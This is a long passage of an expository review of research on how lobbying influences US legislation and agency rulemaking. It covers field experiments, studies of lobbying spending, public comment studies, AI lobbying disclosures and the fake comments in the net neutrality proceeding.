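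Even 12 points is far more than the largest effect of a research sheet within Camp and colleagues' margins of error. The restaurant meetings worked best on legislators who already leaned towards the group's position, as the legislative subsidy model would predict. A relaxed hour may have given them a reason to act on a view they already held. Small groups can hold such meetings too, but an organisation with many lobbyists can hold far more, and the lunches it buys will not appear in campaign finance reports.

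### Messages from constituents

Legislators may respond more to voters than to lobbyists. Daniel Bergan, who studies communication at Michigan State University, estimates that constituents' emails in favor of smoke-free workplace bills raised New Hampshire state legislators' support on the critical votes by 20 percentage points. In Michigan, legislators who received at least one call from a constituent were 11 to 12 per cent more likely to support a bill, as Bergan (2015) reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*. The effect did not depend on the legislators' party or how competitive their district was.

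Whether a call sways a legislator seems to depend on who makes it. In a 2020 experiment that Camp and colleagues describe, a call from an interest group's own staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

These results are encouraging for groups with many supporters and little money, but somebody has to find the constituents and get them to write. Coalitions did this in both of Bergan's states, according to MSUToday (2023), and a company with millions of users could do the same. Most voters can also form an opinion about smoke in their workplace more easily than about the computing threshold in an AI bill. It is also unclear whether the effects would be as large in Congress. The forum post *Writing Your Representatives* points out that both experiments covered state legislators, and federal representatives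 have many more constituents and receive more mail.

### Getting legislators to read about AI

Only one of these experiments on persuasion concerned AI policy. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background about the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics.

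The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links, and registrations and attendance for a webinar on AI. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28 per cent higher among offices that received expert information and 34 per cent higher among those that received a story. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10 to 13 offices per hundred would count as 30 per cent. The results suggest that a group without a technical staff can get a legislator's attention about as well as one with many engineers, at least by email. The small gap between stories and expertise is not evidence that stories work better.

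A later account, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), adds that legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more. This makes it harder to offset industry expertise with free briefings sent by email, because the legislatures that most need outside help are the least likely to open them. Legislators in states without AI laws were more responsive than others.

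Both findings date from before ChatGPT, when few people were writing to state legislators about AI. An email on the subject now competes with far more messages for their attention. In 2021, legislators of both parties were also as interested in ethics as in economic competition, and that may not last. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Schiff and his co-authors, describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examines how partisan divisions develop.

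### Letters written by a machine

If messages from constituents influence votes, a campaign could try sending messages from made-up constituents. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested this in 2020 and described the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six subjects, including gun control and taxes. The researchers used these letters to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, to write more. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, and counted the replies.

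Legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the letters written by humans and 15.4 per cent of those written by AI, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The response rates were almost the same for letters about gun control and health. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the rate for AI letters was about four percentage points lower. Some AI letters contained obvious mistakes. One, from a "Rebecca Johnson" who introduced herself as a single father, made at least one legislator suspicious.

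A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter, since an office may send the same polite answer to everybody. The two-point gap was also measured with GPT-3. Current models write far better and would rarely make the Rebecca Johnson mistake, but legislative staff now also know that a machine may have written any letter they open. Newer studies mostly address other questions. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, ask how people's awareness of AI-written messages affects political communication. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found in three experiments with 4,829 participants that AI-written messages changed attitudes to policy, but the participants were not legislators.

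Language models could also narrow the gap between rich and poor organisations by making letters to legislators cheaper to write. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, had a model from late 2022 judge whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. It was right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.9 per cent for always answering "no". It also drafted letters to the bills' sponsors. In a letter for one drug company, it supported a bill on government negotiation of drug prices and suggested only a vague amendment. Nay then told it to pursue the company's profits and give broader reasons for its requests. In the new letter, it still supported the bill but asked that negotiated prices take account of the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing. Today's models do this kind of work much better. Nay suggests that lower costs might help nonprofits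 and individual citizens more than well-funded organisations. But if everyone can produce a competent letter, legislators may pay less attention to letters and more to the people they meet, and larger organisations keep their advantage in meetings.

### Why experiments rarely reach the text of a law

A company that wants to remove the words "major update" from the testing duty may need to persuade only the committee chair and the lawyer who drafts her amendments. Researchers cannot compare a single chair with a control group. A randomized experiment needs dozens of legislators who can all do the same simple thing, which is why the researchers counted meetings, tweets, clicks, replies and votes, and did not track changes in a bill's wording.

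Other lobbying also continues during every experiment. During the 2018 experiment, dozens of colleges were meeting legislators about student aid while the trade association's president sent his emails. The researchers could measure only the effect of one more message, which may be close to zero even if the whole campaign was effective.

Campaigners, colleges, a think tank and clients of a lobbying firm took part in these experiments, and most made one brief request. Nobody has randomly assigned legislators to several years of lobbying by a large technology company whose staff know the legislators' aides and can supply a draft the same evening. Kalla and Broockman see little reason to think that offices would respond to a liberal group's donors but not to corporate executives. Camp and colleagues note that the lobbyists in their experiment became involved after the contents of the bills were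 largely settled, and that lobbying may have more effect earlier, when legislators are choosing subjects, drafting provisions and amending them in committee.

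## Statistical studies of lobbying money and legislation

Researchers studying how lobbying affects bills have to rely on records of who lobbied, how much they spent and what became of each bill. Most of this research concerns Congress because US organisations have filed lobbying records under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The records are easy to misread because lobbying is not assigned at random.

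### Why a simple comparison misleads

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) covers 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008. It records whether the coal, oil and gas, nuclear or renewable energy industries lobbied on each policy, and on which side. Congress enacted 45 of the policies.

| Who lobbied on the policy | Policies | Enacted |
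|---|---|---|
| None of the four industries | 78 | 0% |
| Supporters only | 225 | 8.4% |
| Opponents only | 68 | 4.4% |
| Both sides | 167 | 13.8% |

Congress enacted 4.4 per cent of the policies that faced only opposition and none of those that the industries ignored. This is probably because companies don't bother to fight a policy that has no chance, rather than because lobbying against a policy helps it pass. The same selection problem arises when lobbyists choose which legislators to visit.

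Spending on one side can also cancel out spending on the other. A company that favors the current law succeeds when the law doesn't change. A bill that dies in committee leaves the same record whether a lobbyist stopped it or the chair never had time for it.

*Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) discusses these obstacles and some ways around them. One way is to find an event that changed the amount of lobbying but had no other connection with the bill, though such events are rare.

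### Ninety-eight issues over four years

Famous cases of lobbying are a poor guide to the usual result, so Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew a random sample of organisations from disclosure reports, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped the participants into 214 "sides" whose members wanted the same outcome, and followed every issue for about four years.

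Policy was unchanged on almost seven in ten issues after two years and on six in ten after four. When it did change, the change was usually large.

Money was a weak predictor of success. The richer side won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the measure of resources, and none of the correlations between an individual organisation's resources and its success reached 0.10. But the study covered only about a hundred issues, so the margin of error on a win rate near 50 per cent is roughly ten points either way. The results are therefore consistent with a modest advantage for the richer side, but not an overwhelming one.

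A well-funded campaign to repeal the 3 per cent tax on telephone bills failed in Congress, which had introduced the tax in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) reports that nearly 100 groups backed the campaign and nobody organised against it. The House passed the repeal in 2000 with two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities, the president vetoed a spending bill that included the repeal, and by the next session the budget surplus had gone. Federal courts ended part of the tax in 2006.

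Baumgartner and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak link between money and success. First, rich and poor organisations often work together. When drug companies and AIDS activists both wanted more federal money for AIDS drugs, each company paid $5,000 towards the lobbying and each activist group paid $500. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so the poorer groups' record is as good as the richer ones'. Second, a large campaign tends to provoke an opposing one, so the sides were fairly even on most issues.

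One side had far more resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on seven of these and won on six. Challengers had it on the other 12 and changed policy on five, which is close to the rate for all issues. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but a side with far more money may be better at stopping a change than at making one.

Business's success may also depend on who opposes it. Business won on nine of the 11 issues where it faced labour unions, but on only nine of 16 against coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations. This suggests that safety groups may do better if they can find allies. The results for AI rules will depend on how often large companies oppose one another. The sample undercounts lawsuits and narrow agency decisions because the researchers started with lobbyists who mostly worked on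 Congress.

### The advantage of defending existing law

Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated how much having more resources helps each kind of side when other factors are equal. They compared sides at the 20th and 80th percentiles of resources relative to their opponents. The last two rows of the table show their estimates for the president's administration.

| Comparison | Defender keeps existing policy for two years | Challenger changes policy within two years |
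|---|---|---|
| Few resources relative to opponents | 76% | 17% |
| Many resources relative to opponents | 94% | 32% |
| Administration not on the other side | 88% | 24% |
| Administration on the other side | 29% | 6% |

A poorly funded defender therefore had a much better chance than a well-funded challenger. Opposition from the White House mattered more than money. After four years, the effect of resources was weaker for defenders and no longer statistically significant for challengers.

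Defenders of the status quo have several chances to stop a bill, and they can easily argue that nobody can be sure what a new law will do. Existing law may also reflect earlier lobbying. In *K Street and the Status Quo*, Baumgartner told Pacific Standard that wealthy interests seldom need a new law: "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it." Laws can therefore favour the wealthy even if money is only weakly linked to policy change.

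Companies sometimes want to change existing law, which puts them in a weaker position than those defending it. For example, a company that wants federal law to override state testing duties has to persuade Congress to act.

### Interest groups and public opinion

In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy. They compared whether the government adopted each change with what people at the middle of the income distribution wanted, what people at the 90th percentile wanted, and which side major interest groups took. Affluent people and business groups appeared to have strong influence and average citizens almost none, which seems to contradict the study of 98 issues.

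Middle-income and affluent people often want the same policies, which makes it hard to separate their influence. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) uses a simulation to argue that the statistical model greatly underestimates the influence of middle-income people.

Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied to another critic, Peter Enns, that he and Page had never claimed that average citizens always lose. He wrote that average citizens often get what they want because affluent people want it too, but that they may not have caused the result. He also found that affluent people were twice as likely as middle-income people to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison used only 5.1 per cent of the data, and that if middle-income people had done equally well on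 those proposals, about 20 outcomes (1.1 per cent of the total) would have changed between 1981 and 2004.

*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) continued the dispute by criticizing Gilens's earlier decision to look separately at questions on which income groups disagreed. Enns argues that this created a Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Four hypothetical proposals show how this can happen.

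| Proposal | Middle-income support | Affluent support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Affluent people support proposals A and B more than middle-income people do, and C and D less. Within each pair, the chance of adoption rises by ten points when middle-income support rises by 20 points. But across all four proposals, middle-income support seems to make no difference, because the average chance of adoption is 30 per cent at every level of that support.

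The same numbers would fit a government that listens only to affluent people, since the chance of adoption is always five percentage points more than half the level of affluent support. The paradox therefore undermines the claim that middle-income people have no influence, but does not show how much they have. Gelman (2026) points out in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, an exchange with Enns, that proposals are still more likely to become law when affluent people support them more than others do. Gelman and Enns agree that the surveys provide no information about the very rich.

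This debate mostly leaves open how much business groups influence policy. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that a few established groups matter, while the total resources on each side cancel out. That would reconcile Gilens and Page's findings with those of Baumgartner and colleagues, who studied 98 issues. But Baumgartner and colleagues also found that sides with more organisations from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies were no more likely to win. On 17 issues, organisations from the list opposed each other.

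### Energy bills in one Congress

Kang used an economic model to estimate the effect of the energy lobbying. In the model, which resembles a Tullock contest, each industry decides whether to lobby on a policy and how much to spend, and each policy has some chance of passing without any lobbying. Disclosure reports give only an organisation's total spending, so Kang estimated how each industry divided its money among policies by assuming that it spent on each one until another dollar was expected to return less than a dollar.

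On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by 0.054 percentage points, and the largest effect was 0.4 points. Yet the industries earned average net returns of 137 to 152 per cent, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to an industry. In a summary of the research, Kang estimates that the policies were worth over $400 billion in total to the major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying.

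The high returns depend partly on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that companies choose their spending well and that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Under those assumptions the average return has to be positive, so the data could not have shown that companies were wasting their money. Kang had one outside check on the model's values: 27 policies that authorised a specific amount of federal spending, mostly on renewable energy. The average amount authorised was $736 million, and the model's average value for a policy directly affecting the renewable industry was $770 million.

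Opposition appeared much more effective than support. Three million dollars spent against a policy could reduce its chance of enactment by up to 1.2 percentage points, while the same amount spent in favour could raise it by at most 0.05 points. However, the margin of error on the larger figure includes zero, and the difference can disappear under a different assumption about how spending affects enactment. A study of the 2009 climate bill, the American Clean Energy and Security Act, provides better evidence. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose money from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. *Informational Lobbying*, a review of the research, expresses 70 per cent confidence that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar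 spent for it.

Kang followed the 493 failed policies for four more years. Congress enacted only two, both meant to prevent oil spills, after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. A policy that fails once is therefore unlikely to pass soon unless something dramatic happens.

Kang's estimates cover only policies that had already appeared in a bill, so they would exclude any policy that oil companies persuaded legislators never to introduce. Kang also left environmental groups out of the contest, because they spent only $35.2 million, about 6 per cent as much as the energy companies and associations.

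### How a tiny effect can pay

Suppose defeating a bill would be worth $500 million to a company, and spending $1 million on lobbying raises the chance of defeat by half a percentage point. The expected gain is 0.005 × $500 million, or $2.5 million. Subtracting the $1 million cost leaves $1.5 million, a net return of 150 per cent.

Now suppose a researcher wants to detect an effect of that size by comparing policies with and without the lobbying, and the usual chance of success is 10 per cent. A common rule gives the number of policies needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

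n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the usual chance of success and δ is the change in it. With p = 0.10 and δ = 0.005, n = 16 × 0.10 × 0.90/0.000025 = 57,600. The researcher would need 115,200 policies in all. Kang found 538 energy policies in one two-year Congress, and at that rate collecting enough would take more than 400 years.

Companies can therefore be right to lobby even when researchers find almost no effect. The average effect Kang estimates is even smaller. Researchers would need about four million policies in each group to detect it by direct comparison, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. If they divided 98 issues into two equal groups with a success rate near 50 per cent, they could reliably detect only differences of about 29 percentage points or more.

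Small effects can also add up. If an industry spent $1 million on each of 200 similar bills, it could expect to change the outcome of one. It would spend $200 million for an expected gain of $500 million, but nobody could tell which bill would have gone the other way without the lobbying.

### The tax rates of companies that lobby

Taxes are easier to measure than the value of a policy, since companies report what they pay. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) used data on all US firms with publicly available financial statements. Firms that spent more on lobbying in one year paid a lower effective tax rate (tax as a share of income) the next year. For the average firm that lobbied, a 1 per cent increase in lobbying spending was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points in that rate.

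Taken literally, the estimate implies an enormous return on lobbying. If a firm with $100 million in taxable profit spends $200,000 on lobbying, another $2,000 would save it at least $500,000. If the relationship were linear, a firm that doubled its lobbying would see its tax rate fall by 50 points or more, which is impossible for most firms. The estimate can therefore apply only to small changes in lobbying, and even then lobbying probably does not cause the whole difference. A firm planning a large investment, for example, may lobby over a tax credit and also pay less tax because of deductions it would have received anyway.

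The spending data also have gaps. In a study of tax lobbying, Cunningham (2025) found that only 68.4 per cent of reports fully complied with the disclosure law. Compliance fell from almost 90 per cent in 2008 to less than 50 per cent in 2017, and was lower for larger firms.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

Many lobbyists used to work for members of Congress. A client may hire one for their knowledge of policy or for their access to a former employer. These lobbyists usually have both, but when a senator leaves office, the senator's former aides lose that access while keeping their knowledge.

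*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used senators' departures from office to estimate the value of lobbyists' connections to them. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24 per cent of the revenue they generated. The fall was immediate and long-lasting. LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* gives the average loss as $177,000, with larger losses for lobbyists connected to members of the committees that control taxes and spending. An early version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), also found the drop after unexpected departures, which makes it unlikely that the lobbyists were simply winding down their work before a senator's planned retirement.

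*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) tracked which subjects lobbyists worked on. When politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists connected to them often switched to the subjects those committees covered. A lobbyist who mainly sold expertise in health policy would have less reason to follow a legislator from a health committee to a defence committee. The study also identified a group of experts whom politicians of both parties listened to, but lobbyists earned extra money more consistently for their contacts than for their expertise.

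These studies are good evidence that clients will pay for contacts, which gives rich organisations an advantage, but they do not show that the contacts changed any law. A legislator may listen to a former aide because she trusts the aide's information, so the value of contacts also fits the informational models. Safety groups with large donors can also hire former aides.

### Studies of AI lobbying disclosures

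Recent studies of AI lobbying, including Tanglis and O'Grady's count of federal lobbyists, are descriptive. AI-related lobbying income reached a record in the last quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Congress was then considering whether to override state AI rules, a dominant lobbying subject that year, so the increase may show companies responding to a bill as much as influencing it.

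None of these studies estimates the effect of lobbying on an AI law, and no published study appears to do so. Even for lobbying in general, Bombardini and Trebbi's *Empirical Models of Lobbying* treats the effect on which policies governments choose as an unresolved question.

Disclosure reports are hard to use in such a study. They list bills and subjects but need not say which side the client took, so Kang had to work out many positions from company websites, news articles and letters to Congress. Hillier adds in *Feeling the Elephant* that the clients and their products are too varied to sort neatly into groups. The reports can also omit small campaigns, because an organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less on them in a quarter, according to *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026).

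Comparing states would still leave researchers with too few cases. Suppose AI companies lobby heavily against a testing requirement in 25 states and hardly at all in the other 25, and the requirement has a 10 per cent chance of passing in each state without their lobbying. By the same rule of thumb, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 24 percentage points. Lobbying could lower the chance of passage by at most 10 points, so researchers would probably miss the effect even if the companies defeated the requirement in all 25 states where they lobbied heavily.

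## Studies of public comments on agency rules

Agency rules are easier to study than bills because the notice-and-comment procedure produces a draft, written public comments and a final text. Researchers can check whether the wording moved towards what a company asked for.

Political scientists use a measure called preference attainment, which records whether the final rule matches what each commenter wanted. Suppose the agency in charge of the imagined testing duty publishes a draft rule requiring a test for every major update. A developer comments that only wholly new models should need one, and a safety group supports the draft. If the final rule covers only new models, a researcher would record that the developer got what it wanted and the safety group did not.

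A high score does not prove that a comment influenced the rule, because the agency's own engineers may have changed their minds or the governor's office may have insisted on the change. Comparing the texts can also miss influence that occurred before the draft was written. If the developer had persuaded the agency a year earlier not to cover updates, the draft and the final rule would be the same, and the developer's comment would seem to have changed nothing.

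Most rules attract few comments. A speaker at the *Forum on Enhancing Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, held by ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, put the median at about 12 comments per rule and the most common number at zero. Rossi and Stack (2023) write that many rulemakings receive no comments from individual citizens or from groups representing workers, consumers or the environment. When only companies have commented, a final rule may suit them simply because the agency received no other requests.

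### Whether business gets more of what it asks for

Early research found little sign that business dominated rulemaking. Marissa Golden (1998), in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process*, studied comments on 11 rules from three federal agencies. Businesses sent most of the comments at two of the agencies, but she found no undue business influence on the final rules. However, with only 11 rules, a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, so she could have missed a considerable business advantage.

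In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee reached the opposite conclusion. They analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of the final rules while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as the proportion of business commenters rose, which fits the idea that concentrated capacity matters. But more companies may comment on rules the agency is already willing to relax, and that would produce the same pattern.

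Business may also have an advantage when the White House budget office reviews important rules, a less public stage at which interest groups can lobby. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

A rule can contain hundreds of requirements, and a single score for the whole rule hides most of them. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) therefore used a language model to break draft rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. They matched 12,243 obligations with about 70,000 comments and checked what happened to each obligation in the final rule.

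The EPA revised 69 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the others. This gap may exist because controversial rules attract more comments and change more. Within the same rulemaking, the link between comments and revisions was weaker and could be due to chance. Obligations with at least one opponent were no more likely to change than those with at least one supporter.

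Comments cannot explain most of the revisions in this study. The percentages imply that the EPA revised about 6,300 obligations, but only 684 obligations had a matching comment, so at least 5,600 changed without one. Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, legal deadlines, the threat of lawsuits and the agency's own reconsideration explain many of these changes.

However, more than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, which is how many organisations submit their longest comments. Fan and Yao recovered only 1,634 attachments, so the EPA may have made some of the revisions that seem unprompted in response to a file they didn't recover, such as a trade association's PDF.

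In the same data, organisations made up most of the commenters on 87 per cent (13 of 15) of the heavily discussed obligations that received only editorial changes, and on 57 per cent of those that changed in substance. This is weak evidence that organised interests are less successful at winning substantive changes, because the first figure covers so few obligations and Fan and Yao had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. When they used a stricter test, organisations were the majority on only four of 111 obligations, too few to compare.

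### Being cited without being followed

Agencies explain their final rules in a long introduction that often mentions particular comments, but a company whose comment is cited there many times may not have changed the rule. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) compared citations with changes to the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, and found that about two-thirds of the citations came with no change. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, reports that Love found agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

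Love's explanation is that agencies answer the commenters most able to sue, whether or not the agencies agree with them, because a court may strike down a rule if the agency has ignored an important objection. Levin (2025) traces how the Supreme Court came to describe responding to comments as a procedural duty. In Love's account, legal capacity helps commenters get a reply, but the agency keeps control of the policy.

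The other third of the citations do not all show influence either, since the agency may have wanted the change anyway. Love's result also affects how to read *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026), which studies comments that members of Congress sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2010 and 2022. The commission responded more to better comments, but no more to comments from committee chairs or members of the majority party than to those from other members. But Kinnard measured responses by citations, and the commission may answer a well-argued letter carefully without changing the rule.

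### Mass campaigns and charities with corporate donors

Groups with little money may hope to make up for it by getting many people to comment. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord found in *Public Pressure* that 100 organisations had mobilised more than 80 per cent of all public comments, and that most of these organisations lobbied in the same public interest coalitions. So the millions of people who comment do so on relatively few rules, mostly ones that these organisations have chosen.

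In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord tested whether public pressure campaigns work by grouping commenters into coalitions, taking a random sample of rules and judging by hand whether each coalition got the policy it wanted. He found little evidence that public pressure directly makes a coalition more successful. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, and public campaigns made members more likely to get involved. But members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public interest coalitions ran most of the campaigns. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, his related study of 182 rulemakings, found that tribal governments and community groups living with pollution were among the least likely to get the changes they sought.

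An earlier study by Steven Balla and colleagues covered 1,049 letter-writing campaigns on 22 EPA rules. The EPA was more likely to refer to detailed comments than to form letters, and its changes matched the requests in detailed comments more closely. Judge-Lord objects to comparing the two because the same group may use both to seek the same result. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has lawyers who write long comments and a digital team that gathers short letters. The form letters might help the lawyers' comment succeed even if no official cites them. His own results give that idea only limited support, but groups may choose to campaign when they expect to do badly, which would make campaigns look less useful than they are.

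Companies can also gain support from organisations that seem independent. Marianne Bertrand and four co-authors (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, linked comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from corporate foundations to charities. They found three patterns:

- Shortly after receiving a grant from a company, a charity was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company.
- The wording of its comment was closer to the company's than the wording of other charities' comments on the rule.
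- The agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment when charities it had recently funded had also commented.

The grants need not have changed anyone's opinion. A company may fund charities that already agree with it so that they can take part, as in the legislative subsidy model. Similar wording is imperfect evidence of agreement, since two commenters can use the same technical terms to argue for opposite things. Even so, an official who doesn't know about the grants may count one interest as two. The same problem would arise if a donor to AI safety groups funded several organisations to comment on the testing duty.

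### Too much information to read

Wendy Wagner argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that large companies can also benefit from the volume of their comments. An agency must address every significant comment or risk losing in court. Commenters face no penalty for sending too much, and a party that omits an objection may be unable to raise it in a later lawsuit. Well-resourced parties therefore have good reasons to send hundreds of pages of technical and legal detail. Agency staff spend their time answering it, and groups with fewer experts cannot follow the argument and drop out. Wagner calls the result information capture.

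Suppose 12 companies each send 400 pages of comments on the testing duty. Three officials who each read 40 pages a day would finish the 4,800 pages in 40 working days. A safety group with one engineer who reads at the same speed would need 120 working days, or about six months. By then, without anyone lying or breaking a rule, the officials would have moved to other work after hearing the companies' answers to one another but no answer from the safety group.

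Some evidence fits Wagner's account. She and two co-authors studied 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic substances and found that regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research that found individuals tended to send many comments with little new information, while organised interests sent enormous comments that seemed designed to fill the record for a later lawsuit.

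Long comments can also be useful. In a survey by Topazian and colleagues, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. *DOCKET* (2026), which describes a test for AI systems that work with public comments, reports that many commenters show expertise and address specific parts of a rule, contrary to the common belief that poor comments swamp agencies. Useful comments make overload harder to identify, because researchers would need to know whether an agency could have used the information with more time, and comment files do not record that.

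One response is to skip the comment stage. US agencies can do this for "good cause", and may then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is open to comment only afterwards. Harvard EELP's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) examines how agencies use these exceptions. *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that the current procedure drains agencies' resources and gives business an outsized role. But skipping the comment stage removes a small safety group's only guaranteed chance to be heard, while a company with contacts in the agency can still reach officials directly.

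### Comments on AI

If information capture is happening in AI policy, we might expect companies' comments to contain more technical evidence than anyone else's. Tran and colleagues tested this with comments on 40 federal dockets, the public files for a proposed rule or other request for comment. They started with 13,698 comments and dropped duplicates, comments shorter than two pages, and a few other kinds of file, which left 2,664. Businesses sent 709 of these, more than any other type of commenter. The researchers used language models to help find and classify the sources each comment cited.

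Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. A typical business comment cited about four sources. The table below shows how many sources other commenters cited for each source a business cited. "Unclear" marks differences that could be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.19 (unclear) |
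| Civil society group | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.57 | 2.84 (unclear) |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13 (unclear) | 3.33 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone give business an information advantage. They note that AI companies have themselves called for "evidence-based policymaking".

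Trade associations cite legal sources at over three times the rate of businesses, but both rates are low. The statistical model implies roughly one legal source for every 11 typical business comments and one for every three or four from trade associations. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case. If so, a company that belongs to an association gets both kinds of comment, and the association's may be more useful in a later lawsuit.

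These results only partly test Wagner's argument. She was concerned about the total amount an agency has to read, but the researchers compared comments of equal length and left out supplementary attachments such as reports. Citations are also an imperfect measure of technical content, because a developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anyone. Neither the agency nor a safety group can check such claims. The business category also includes far more than AI developers.

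A related worry is that companies cite research they produced themselves, as food companies have done in public health consultations. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but this share was not reliably different from that of other groups. Thirty-eight organisations made 55 per cent of all such citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Businesses' own research articles were more often preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, than the other articles they cited. Preprints made up 64 per cent of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. That difference may matter less in AI than in other fields, because preprints are a normal way to publish AI research and made up 42 per cent of all the research citations.

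The study describes what commenters submitted but cannot show whether anyone in government acted on it. Some of the dockets are requests for information, which agencies issue before drafting a rule, so there is no draft to compare with a final rule. Many of the dockets have not led to any regulation. A business comment that cited four sources may have influenced officials more than a university comment that cited ten.

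### Millions of fake comments

The largest known abuse of the comment system concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all websites alike. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general investigated and reported in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

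The country's largest broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal through a group called Broadband for America. The campaign spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. Marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters by offering rewards such as gift cards. Several instead made up people's consent and submitted comments in their names. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three of the marketing firms paid $4.4 million in penalties.

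There was also fraud on the other side. A 19-year-old college student used software and invented names to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, almost as many as the industry produced with its $4.2 million campaign. A determined person could therefore generate comments on that scale for almost nothing, years before language models could write a convincing letter.

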